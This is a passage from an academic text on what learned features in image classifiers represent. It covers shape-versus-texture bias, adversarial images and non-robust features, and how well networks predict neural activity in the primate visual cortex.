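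| What the feature follows | 490 furry cats | 490 bare elephants | 10 hairless cats | 10 elephants in blankets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| elephant shape | silent | active | silent | active |
| elephant texture | silent | active | active | silent |
| either one | silent | active | active | active |
| both together | silent | active | silent | silent |

Of the 1,000 photographs, only the 20 unusual ones distinguish the four possibilities, and both kinds of unusual photograph are necessary. Without the elephants in blankets, for example, "elephant texture" and "either one" would predict the same responses.

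These 20 photographs also have a large effect on training. Suppose the network uses only texture and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Each ordinary photograph then adds −log 0.99, or 0.01, to the loss, and each unusual one adds −log 0.01, or 4.6. The 20 unusual photographs contribute 92 of the total loss of about 102, so training strongly favours any change that classifies them correctly. The network could do this by using shape or by memorising the 20 photographs, so a researcher should check the feature's responses on new photographs of the same kinds.

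If the cues agree in all 1,000 photographs, the four rows of the table become identical. A network that uses shape and one that uses texture can then have the same loss, and we cannot tell them apart by recording a feature's responses to such photographs, however many we use. Which cue the network learns therefore depends on things other than the loss, such as its architecture and initial weights.

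In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) trained several types of network on 5,000 simple drawings in which every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so either shape or texture was enough to tell them apart. The networks learned the task almost perfectly. When Kayyam put dots in the squares and stripes in the circles, the networks mostly classified them by texture. A convolutional network that allowed only a few units to be active at once used shape more, but this did not carry over to textured pictures of digits and clothes.

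Kayyam concludes that the bias comes from the architecture and that more data will not remove it. The experiment does show that architecture matters when either cue fits the training data. But training the same architecture on the repainted version of ImageNet changed which cue it followed, so data can matter just as much when only one cue fits. Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, and that the bias returns when the images change again.

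### Three candidates for the normal environment

Suppose the cues agreed in all 1,000 photographs and the network learned a feature that follows texture. If someone then shows the network a hairless cat, the feature becomes active and the network answers "elephant", which is wrong by the standard of the labels. Whether the feature also misrepresents the cat depends on its content. Under charitable interpretation, that content is whatever explains the network's success in its normal environment, and at least three environments could count as normal.

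If we assume the feature was accurate on the training set, we still can't tell whether it represents elephant shape or elephant texture, because either would make it accurate for all 1,000 photographs. The feature's causes give a reason to prefer texture. It responded to the skin, and its correlation with shape explains the network's success only because shape and texture occurred together. On this interpretation, the feature correctly represents the elephant texture on the cat, and the mistake comes later, when the network treats that texture as evidence of an elephant.

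Another candidate is the set of conditions in which the designers intended the network to work. If they wanted it to name the animal whatever is on its surface, those conditions include hairless cats, which can be identified correctly only by shape. The feature's role is then to indicate an elephant's shape, so it misrepresents the cat's shape. But this interpretation requires the designers to have had a definite intention. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes the intended solution as being "in the eye of the beholder", and a photograph's label gives only the right name, not the way to find it. The network must also succeed at the intended task reasonably often. If shape and texture conflicted in most of the intended images, a network that followed texture would usually fail, and the content "elephant shape" would have no success to explain.

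The third candidate is the world in which people use the network. Identical copies can then differ in content, as Visua and Twin Visua do. Suppose customs officers use one copy to find goods made of elephant hide. When the feature responds to an elephant-hide handbag, the response is a success and correctly represents the bag's texture. If a nature reserve uses another copy to count elephants at a waterhole, the feature's response to a buffalo covered in grey mud misrepresents the buffalo's shape. A toy shop might use a third copy to sort plush animals, which all have the same fur. The network would fail at this task, so charitable interpretation would assign the feature no content there.

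| Normal environment | Content of the feature | Response when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|
| training set | elephant texture, because of what causes the activity | correctly represents texture |
| designers' task of naming animals | elephant shape | misrepresents shape |
| use by customs officers | elephant texture | correctly represents texture |
| use at a waterhole | elephant shape | misrepresents shape |
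| use in a toy shop | none | neither |

Theories that derive a feature's content from what training selected it for would also start from the training set. They have the same problem when the cues always agree, because the training set then can't settle which cue the feature represents.

The X-ray case suggests that the output and the internal features may need to be interpreted differently. Doctors would read a positive output as a claim that the patient has COVID-19, so it is false when the patient is healthy. But if a feature responds to the style of a letter printed on the X-ray, it is more informative to say that the feature correctly indicates that style and that the error lies in using it to predict COVID-19. Calling it a COVID-19 feature that misrepresents the lungs would hide the reason for the failure. The more informative description also points to fixes, such as covering the markers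 or collecting both groups of X-rays from the same hospitals. For this purpose, it is better to interpret features by reference to the training set and the output by reference to the intended task.

### Do networks form abstract categories?

If a network sorts animals by their skin, it is doubtful whether it has learned the category "elephant" at all. In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks do form abstract categories from experience. He connects this with a puzzle in John Locke's account of general ideas. The idea of a triangle has to cover both equilateral triangles and those with unequal sides, yet no single triangle can be both.

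Buckner's solution is a process he calls transformational abstraction. Each stage of the network converts its input into a form less affected by "nuisance variation", which means differences that don't matter to the category, such as a chair's position in the photograph or the angle of view. After enough stages, very different chairs produce similar activity. The network doesn't need an image of a chair with inconsistent properties, and according to Buckner, it doesn't need a learning mechanism specific to chairs either.

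The texture experiments raise the question of which differences count as nuisance variation, because ResNet-50 ignored some differences between images but not always the ones people would ignore. A person who sees a cat with an elephant's skin ignores the skin and categorizes the image by its outline, whereas ResNet-50 usually categorized such images by texture. With basic training, it also tolerated large changes to an object's overall form, keeping 83% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues divided photographs into a 3 × 3 grid and rearranged the pieces.

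When training on repainted photographs turned texture into nuisance variation, the same architecture became much less sensitive to texture, as Buckner's account of the mechanism would predict. However, this evidence counts against inferring from a network's high accuracy that it has formed the same category as people. A network could recognise chairs in photographs by their upholstery and the floors beneath them, which the examples share, without identifying what makes them chairs.

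Buckner's paper appeared before the cue-conflict results, but one of its caveats can be used to answer them. His claim is only about "subjective category representations", which can belong to one individual and need not match anyone else's. He does not claim that networks have concepts in the strict sense, which require agreement between people and objective standards of correctness. A network that groups a hairless cat with elephants may therefore have formed an abstract category of its own.

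The reply saves the claim but weakens it. If the category is whatever the network groups together, the hairless cat belongs in it and the network has not misclassified the cat. Calling the grouping a mistake requires a standard from outside the network, such as the labels or the designers' task. The abstraction Buckner describes can explain how a network comes to treat different images alike, but not which of those images it should treat alike.

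### What interventions can settle

Researchers can settle more of these questions by changing images and internal activity than by collecting more photographs in which the cues agree. Conflict images and swapped markers show which property controls the output. Suppressing a property shows how much ordinary accuracy depends on it, if the transformations are comparable. Internal interventions can show whether the network uses information that its answers don't reveal. *Shape or Texture* (2021) found that convolutional networks contain a surprising amount of information about object shape at every stage. When researchers removed all but selected shape-specific or texture-specific neurons, the effect on performance depended on how much the network relied on those neurons.

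Similar tests could show what caused the mistake about the hairless cat. Suppose a researcher replaces the activity of the texture feature with activity recorded from an image of a furry cat, and the answer changes from "elephant" to "cat". If a similar replacement of the shape features makes no difference, the texture feature caused the wrong answer. Retraining the last layer might be enough to correct the mistake if the network has usable information about shape. Otherwise, the earlier layers have to change too.

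These results would be the same if the customs officers had commissioned the network to find elephant hide. The feature would respond to the same skin and affect the output in the same way, but the officers would have no reason to call its response an error.

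## Adversarial images: accurate features that people cannot see

Some features follow patterns that a researcher can see and name, such as the texture of an elephant's skin. Networks also respond to patterns that people cannot see. The evidence comes from adversarial images, which are designed to make a network answer wrongly. In the best-known example, a network correctly classifies a photograph of a panda, but labels it "gibbon" after a change too faint for people to notice.

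### How to fool a classifier

An attacker usually finds the change in much the same way as feature visualisation synthesises an image, but starts from a photograph instead of noise. Let L(x, t) be the loss the network would have on image x if the correct label were t, for example "gibbon". Each step changes the pixels in the direction that lowers this loss:

x ← x − η ∂L(x, t)/∂x

If a step takes the image further than a set distance ε from the original, the attacker moves it back to that distance.

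Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose they range from 0 to 1 and a unit weights each one by either +0.01 or −0.01. If every number changes by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's total rises by 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15. Random noise of the same size is much less harmful because the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about 0.04.

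Some adversarial images are easier to notice, such as fooling images, which are abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Attackers can also use physical objects. Buckner describes patterned glasses that made a face-recognition network identify a female researcher as a male colleague 88% of the time.

An adversarial image designed for one network often gets the same wrong label from other networks with different weights and training data. This is hard to explain if adversarial images exploit accidents in one network's weights.

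### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the faint changes contain real information about the labels. They tested this in four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They altered each training photograph slightly, until the classifier gave it a different label. A photograph of a dog might now get the label "cat".
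3. They replaced the photograph's correct label with this new one. To a person, the resulting collection looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.
4. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad categories. For CIFAR-10, each number in a photograph typically changed by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

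| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered, with new labels determined by the old ones | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. Suppose there are only two categories, and every altered dog is labeled "cat" and every altered cat "dog". A new network can fit these labels by learning that things that look like dogs are "cats", or by learning the faint pattern that made the first classifier answer "cat". The first rule labels an ordinary photograph of a cat "dog", while the second labels it "cat". A network that relied only on what people can see would therefore get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong.

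Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function from images to numbers. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

average of [ lowest value of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose two features each have an average of 0.8. If an attacker can shift the first by at most 0.2, its average under attack is still 0.6. If an attacker can shift the second by 1.5, its average falls to −0.7, and it now indicates the wrong label. The second feature is useful but non-robust. On this definition, a non-robust feature is something a network computes in response to a faint pattern in the image, not the pattern itself.

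Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature equally, since the loss depends only on how well they predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive property. Their proposal also explains why the same adversarial images fool several networks, since networks that learn from similar photographs are likely to pick up the same faint patterns. They trained five architectures on photographs altered to fool a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these photographs, the more often adversarial images made for the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks with that architecture.

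### Objections to the experiment

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), a comment on the paper in the online journal *Distill*, tested whether the new network might have learned from visible properties after all. A small change towards "cat" could slightly strengthen whatever already looks catlike, and even a slight trace could help if the labels are otherwise random. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly relabelled photographs, so visible properties explain part of the network's 63.3% in the table. When the old labels determined the new ones, the classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The network's 43.7% in that case is therefore better evidence that it learned from features people cannot see.

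Eric Wallace objected that the altered photographs simply pass on what the first classifier had learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this is their own hypothesis. The second network could have succeeded on ordinary photographs only if the patterns it learned from the alterations also occur in them and predict the correct labels.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial images contain no useful patterns. Nakkiran designed images that fooled their target network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Images made in the usual way fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. In a repeat of the relabelling experiment with the new images, the network gave the correct label to 2.5% of ordinary photographs and the shifted label to 75.9%, which showed that it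 had learned only the features people can see. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this result and said they had never claimed that all adversarial images depend on useful features.

Nakkiran's figures for the usual adversarial images also show that the original result depends on how the changes to the images are limited. When the change to each number in the image was limited, the new network gave the correct label to 23.7% of ordinary photographs and the shifted label to 40.4%, so it relied more on visible properties. When the total change was limited, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, so it relied more on the faint patterns.

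Nakkiran calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because every collection of data has non-robust features under it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) explains part of the problem by describing two kinds of useful feature that meet the definition. One kind adds up many faint patterns that are each nearly useless. The other mixes a visible, useful property with a useless one that is easy to change. Only the relabelling experiment distinguishes them, because an attacker would change just the useless part of the second kind, and a new network could not learn anything from that change about ordinary photographs.

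Later papers disagree about what the faint patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts that people can name, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful, because a network should be able to learn good representations from useful features alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts both sides of the original debate and separates adversarial images that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights.

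### Are people sensitive to the same patterns?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 fooling images and asked them to guess how a network had labelled each one. Given a choice between the network's label and a random label from the set, people chose the network's 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone suggest that a network's answer may be less strange than it seems. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, but a classifier has to choose a label and cannot express this difference.

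Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found much weaker agreement between people and the network. In one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people chose among all 48 labels, and about 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. But a participant needed to choose the network's label for only two images to count as agreeing, and about 45% would have done so by guessing blindfolded. On average, people chose the network's label for about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance.

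The choice of labels also mattered. A network labelled one image, a bright orange curve, as a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, which can all have a similar shape and colour. With alternatives like these, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People seem to have used obvious properties to rule out unlikely labels. For another set of images, which looked like television static, agreement was no better than chance.

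Neither study provides much evidence about changes as faint as those in the relabelling experiment. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but they thought the limits of human eyesight might be the reason. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested faint changes. They altered the same photograph in two ways, for example once towards "cat" and once towards "truck", and asked people, with no time limit, which version looked more like a cat. When no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people 52% of the time chose the version altered towards the category they were asked about. A network that had not been used to design the images chose that version 85.3% of the time.

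The effect on people is tiny but statistically reliable. When people had to say instead which version looked more like a truck, their answers shifted towards the other image, so they were not just choosing the more distorted one. Images designed with transformers affected people more than images designed with convolutional networks, perhaps because the transformers' changes tended to follow the edges of objects.

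Training a network to resist attacks makes it respond to images much more as people do. Adversarial training finds the most harmful permitted change to each training photograph, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered version. This discourages the network from relying on non-robust features. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to design image changes and showed people the altered images for a fifth of a second. With the largest changes in the main tests, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers.

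These changes were larger than those in the relabelling experiment. They averaged about 20 brightness levels out of 255 over the whole image, although the distance from the original was less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. The comparison with the ordinary network shows that size alone does not explain the effect. People respond to many of the patterns that robustly trained networks use, but only very weakly to those that ordinary networks use.

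Veerabadran and colleagues note that larger training datasets make both convolutional networks and transformers more robust. Adversarial images still cause errors, however. By 2025, a better understanding of networks' internals had helped both attackers and defenders, and neither side was clearly ahead.

### What could such a feature represent?

Suppose a feature responds to a faint pattern found in most photographs of cats and few others, and raises the score for "cat". It carries information about cats that later layers use, and without it the network would make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. Under charitable interpretation, the feature has some content because it helps the network succeed in its training environment, but people have no word for the pattern. The table compares four ways to describe the feature when an attacker adds the pattern to a photograph of a dog.

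| Content assigned to the feature | Ordinary photograph of a cat | Dog with the pattern added |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | accurate | mistaken |
| a new word for the pattern | accurate | accurate |
| only a mathematical description | correctly calculated | correctly calculated |
| none | neither | neither |

As with the markers on X-rays, it is more informative to say that the feature correctly indicates the pattern than to say that it represents "cat". The mistake is to treat the pattern as evidence of a cat. "Cat" is the most familiar content, and it suits a theory like Millikan's, which is based on how later layers use the feature, but it does not explain why the altered photograph fooled the network.

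To say that a feature accurately represents a pattern people cannot see, we need a name for the pattern, such as "catgrain". If the name meant only "whatever activates this feature", it would be empty, because the feature could never be wrong. We need another way to tell whether an image contains catgrain, and other networks could provide one. If ten separately trained networks respond to the same pattern in a photograph and an eleventh does not, we could reasonably say that the eleventh missed it.

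Buckner's comparison with colour vision supports this option. Many animals have four types of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three, so a bird may see a striking contrast in plumage that looks plain to us. The contrast is a real property of the feathers that zoologists can measure with instruments. A bird's visual state can represent it even though people have no everyday word for it.

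A new word can still be useless for prediction. Buckner recalls the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green before some time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, yet we expect later emeralds to be green rather than blue. W. V. Quine suggested that we prefer properties like green because evolution made our ancestors notice properties that helped them survive. If so, our lack of a word for catgrain may have more to do with what our ancestors needed to notice than with what photographs contain. We should judge the word by whether it helps us predict how networks respond to new images.

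A purely mathematical description doesn't need a word for the feature. Egan could say that the feature's formula and the correlation between its value and cats in ordinary photographs already explain the network's success. A gloss is supposed to make such an explanation understandable to people, but this feature may not have one. Browne and Swift, in *semantics and explanation*, describe a related case. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a higher income that would have led a bank to approve a loan. Formally, this is the same as an adversarial example. Browne and Swift argue that the difference is semantic. We know what a higher income is, but a list of 150,528 small changes to pixels means nothing to us.

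In practice, as with curve detectors, a learned feature's formula is usually too long to understand, whereas a good word for the feature would help researchers predict how it responds to new images.

Denying that the feature has any content is harder to defend. If contents had to be things that people can see or name, the bird's state would have no content either. The denial is more plausible for the alterations that Nakkiran found, which fool one network without adding anything that predicts the label in ordinary photographs. A new content would not explain any success in those cases. If the alterations activate a feature that normally indicates whiskers, the feature misrepresents the image. The relabelling experiment can therefore help decide whether a feature's response is an error. If a new network can learn about real cats from the altered photographs, the alterations contain a pattern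 that a feature could represent accurately.

If many faint patterns turn out to be small parts of noses and whiskers, we may need fewer new words to describe them. "Fine whisker detail" would be an imprecise but useful description of what such a feature represents.

### Signal, noise or artefact

Critics of Ilyas and colleagues tended to see non-robust features as responses to noise, while defenders saw them as responses to real patterns in the data. Buckner proposes that some may respond to artefacts, which are systematic patterns created by the interaction between an instrument and the world. Examples include lens flare and the Doppler effect, which makes a train's horn seem to change pitch as the train passes. Somebody who doesn't understand the Doppler effect may conclude that the horn itself has changed, but weather forecasters use the effect to measure speed.

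Buckner's closest comparison is with Fourier series, which approximate a signal by adding waves of different frequencies. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but gives the wrong value for the signal there. In a heartbeat recording, it could help someone find the rhythm, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a serious mistake.

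Suppose a device becomes active whenever a signal overshoots. Its state is accurate if it represents "the signal jumps here" and mistaken if it represents "the signal is this high". What the state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it, so calling the overshoot an artefact does not settle the question. Likewise, a non-robust feature could be a good indicator of cats even if the pattern it responds to is not part of a cat.

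Buckner leaves open whether such features are worth using. Discarding them could hinder science. He speculates that networks may predict the shapes of proteins so well because they track complex patterns that people cannot grasp. But relying on the features without knowing their origin is risky. He recommends classifying the different types and finding out which architectures and settings produce them. Early image generators, for example, left checkerboard patterns in their pictures, which researchers traced to one step of the calculation and then changed that step.

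He also recommends triangulation, which is much like Räz's robustness analysis. A pattern that appears with several different methods is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. By this test, Nakkiran's adversarial images reveal peculiarities of a single network, whereas the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are shared by several architectures. This overlap is only moderate evidence that the patterns are not artefacts, since, as Dujmović and colleagues point out, convolutional networks are very similar by design. The slight human response to faint changes is more independent evidence, because human vision developed without any of these networks or their training photographs. But Veerabadran and colleagues designed their images to fool several networks at once, which probably favoured the patterns that different systems are most likely to share.

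## Networks that predict activity in the visual cortex

People's slight sensitivity to adversarial changes suggests that brains and networks pick up some of the same patterns. Recordings from monkeys provide stronger evidence of a resemblance. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects respond to images much as neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) do. IT is a late stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. The networks had learned from labelled photographs, without any brain data.

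This finding seems to offer an easier way to work out what a network's features represent. An IT neuron belongs to an animal that uses its eyes to find food and avoid danger, so facts about the animal's life might determine what the neuron represents. If a network's features matched such neurons closely enough, a researcher could infer that they represent the same things.

### Predicting a neuron from a network

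To measure the match, researchers show the same images to a monkey and a network. For each neuron, they then fit a linear regression, which predicts the neuron's response from the activations a₁ to aₙ in one layer:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Researchers fit the regression's weights on some of the images and test it on the rest. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, fitted the weights on 90% of 2,560 images and predicted the responses to the other 10% at 168 electrodes in IT. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. Brain-Score, an online ranking of networks, uses this method for several areas of the visual cortex and also compares the networks' behaviour with that of people and monkeys.

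Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1 with a neuron's responses, because the neuron responds differently each time it receives the same image. The noise ceiling estimates the best score that this variation allows. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) divided the repeated showings of each image into two halves and correlated a neuron's responses between the halves. Suppose this correlation is 0.6. Each half contains only half of the data, so a standard formula raises this to 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75 for the full data. If the model's predictions also correlate at 0.6 with the responses, its corrected score is 0.6²/0.75² = 0.64, or 64% of the variance that a model could explain.

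The ceiling varies between animals. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), its median was 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for another, so the same uncorrected score would be closer to the ceiling for the first monkey. Some researchers correct the correlation instead of its square. In *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026), this correction raised ResNet-50's correlation with neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, from 0.78 to 0.85.

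These scores are impressive, but the regression is a kind of probe that predicts a neuron's response instead of a label. The network's later layers may never combine the activations the way the regression does.

Two other early findings made the resemblance look deeper. In their review *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount that a network trained only to classify objects predicted neurons better than a network trained directly on the neurons' responses. This suggested that recognising objects had shaped the visual cortex too, though the inference became less clear when networks trained without labels also predicted neurons well. The order of a network's layers also seemed to match the order of areas in the brain. According to *STSBench*, a dataset of recordings from the visual cortex, early layers best predict V1, and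 later layers best predict the intermediate area V4 and IT. However, in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans of areas V1 to V4 and found that the networks did not need to learn a hierarchy to predict these areas.

### Better classifiers stopped being better models

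For several years, networks that classified more accurately also predicted IT more accurately. Linsley, Feng and Serre report that this trend ended at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best networks explained about half of the variance in IT. Beyond that point, scores on Brain-Score fell as accuracy rose. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classified photographs better than people did, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019.

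An earlier experiment by Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, suggests why. They tested 135 networks on recordings that showed which parts of a photograph drove each neuron. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that accompany faces, but in the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted these neurons often responded strongly to the background. The researchers then trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on parts of a photograph other than those people considered important. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others, so the mismatch seems to come more from the training than from the architecture.

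Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 networks themselves, which let them vary the size of the network and the amount of data separately. They fitted the following curves, in which 1 is the best possible score and C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

The first curve never rises above 0.48, however much computation goes into training. The second keeps rising towards 1, but slowly. Ten times more computation multiplies the remaining gap by 10^(−0.06), or 0.87, so halving the gap takes about 100,000 times more computation. Gokce and Schrimpf found that the match with neurons levels off, while the other studies found that it declines, perhaps because those studies included networks trained on far larger internet datasets. Both results undermine the idea that a network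 must become more like a brain as it gets better at recognising objects. Gokce and Schrimpf also found that some convolutional networks matched neurons fairly well before any training, so part of the score comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network has learned.

By 2026, the regression score also no longer distinguished between the best networks. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who had watched over 1,000 short videos. Networks with very different designs and training had nearly equal scores. The best predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did.

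Höfling and colleagues therefore added a test of how brain regions relate to one another. For example, one person's V1 might have a similarity of 0.8 to another person's V1, 0.6 to the neighbouring area V2 and 0.2 to a region that responds to faces. A network layer with similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 to the same three regions resembles V1 fairly well but has the wrong pattern, because it is most similar to the face region. These patterns were very stable from person to person, yet even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a good regression score may be enough for a tool that predicts brain activity, but that a claim about how the brain computes needs more evidence.

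### Predictions for unfamiliar images

In most of these studies, the test images came from the same collection as the images used to fit the regression. Madan and colleagues instead tested the regression on images that differed systematically from those used to fit it, using recordings from seven monkeys that had seen 8,233 photographs. In one test, they fitted the regression to the three quarters of the photographs with the lowest contrast and tested it on the quarter with the highest. They did the same for hue, saturation, brightness and colour temperature. For eight networks, the regressions kept between 20% and 66% of the performance they achieved on a random quarter of the photographs.

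Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, used a larger shift. They fitted regressions on ResNet-50 to the responses of V4 neurons to images of objects on natural backgrounds, then tested them on computer-generated abstract patterns. The correlation between predicted and actual responses exceeded 0.6 at 85% of recording sites for the object images but at only 38% for the patterns. Regressions fitted to the patterns predicted responses to patterns better, but predicted almost nothing about responses to the object images.

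The network's activity therefore contains enough information to predict the neurons' activity for either kind of image, but the weights that work for one kind fail for the other. This is a problem for anyone who wants to assign the neurons' contents to the network's features. A real adder's mapping from states to numbers keeps working for numbers that nobody has tried, and a combination of features with the same function as a neuron should likewise keep matching the neuron's activity on new images. The regression may be partly responsible for the failure, since a narrow set of images may not be enough to find the right weights. Fitting it to both kinds of image together would be a fairer test of whether any weights work for both.

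Unfamiliar images can also reveal differences between networks that otherwise perform similarly. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, scanned eight people who looked at 284 artificial images, including noise, spiral gratings and single words. Regressions fitted to responses to natural scenes predicted responses to these images less well, and their accuracy tended to fall further the more the responses differed from those to natural scenes. A vision transformer and AlexNet, an early convolutional network, differed by at most 10 percentage points of explained variance in any part of the visual cortex on natural scenes, but by up to 25 points on the artificial images, where the transformer did better in both early and late areas. Ren and Bashivan found that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks often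 generalised better too, although a network's accuracy at recognising objects in unusual images did not indicate how well it would predict neurons' responses to unusual images.

### Metamers and shared mistakes

Researchers can also test a system by finding which differences it ignores. *MAME*, a paper on human vision, defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. For example, a suitable mixture of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow light to most people. The unit with weights of −1, 0 and +1 in its three columns also has metamers. It ignores the middle column, so it gives 240 both for a patch with column brightnesses of 10, 10 and 90 and for one with 10, 90 and 90.

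A researcher can make metamers for a whole network much as in feature visualisation, by adjusting noise until a chosen layer responds as it does to a particular photograph. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) found that these images could be unrecognisable to people even though the network treated them like the original. If a feature is equally active for a photograph of a horse and a metamer that looks like static, it may misrepresent the static or it may represent a pattern that both images share, as with adversarial images. Either way, the metamer shows that the network groups images differently from people, which a good regression score on photographs would not reveal.

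Mistakes provide another comparison. If a person and a network both name 80% of images correctly, they will agree about which images are hard to some extent by chance. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a total of 68%. Error consistency measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

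With an observed agreement of 84%, κ would be (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, report that a 2020 study found κ close to zero between people and a range of networks. Networks trained on much larger datasets, such as CLIP, later did better. But for images reduced to their edges, κ was still only 0.17 between people and the ten networks ranked highest on Brain-Score. In the example above, a κ of 0.17 would mean about 73% agreement, compared with the 68% expected by chance.

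This can be reconciled with the steady rise in Gokce and Schrimpf's behavioural score, which measures how often primates and networks confuse particular objects in undistorted images. Two systems can both tend to confuse dogs with bears but misclassify different dogs. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that, image by image, the decisions favoured by activity in V4 and IT were more similar between two monkeys than between monkeys and networks.

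### Does good prediction show a shared mechanism?

Bowers and colleagues object to inferring shared mechanisms from successful predictions. They point out that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, even though the two work in completely different ways.

They describe simulations that show how this could happen in vision. The simulations used representational similarity analysis, which compares how different each system's responses are for every pair of images. Suppose a monkey's IT responses to faces and animals differ by 1 unit, those to animals and cars by 2, and those to faces and cars by 3. Someone could add a small patch of pixels to every photograph, at position 0 for faces, 1 for animals and 3 for cars. A network that used only the patch would classify the photographs perfectly. If its activity depended on the patch's position, the differences between its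 responses would also be 1, 2 and 3, even though it used no information about the faces, animals or cars themselves. In the simulations, the researchers chose the positions in a similar way, and networks that relied on the patches matched monkey IT about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs.

Nobody has shown that the networks on Brain-Score work like this, but the simulations show that a high similarity score doesn't rule it out. Texture is a more realistic candidate for such a confound. It accompanies shape in ordinary photographs, so a network's texture features could predict neurons that respond to shape. Bowers and colleagues add that networks whose activity varies in more independent directions tend to predict neurons better, whatever their other properties, perhaps only because the regression has more independent signals to combine. They also found that a network's rank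 can change greatly from one dataset to another. One network scored 0.783 on a set of V1 recordings, which put it in the top ten, but 0.245 on another, which put it below 110th.

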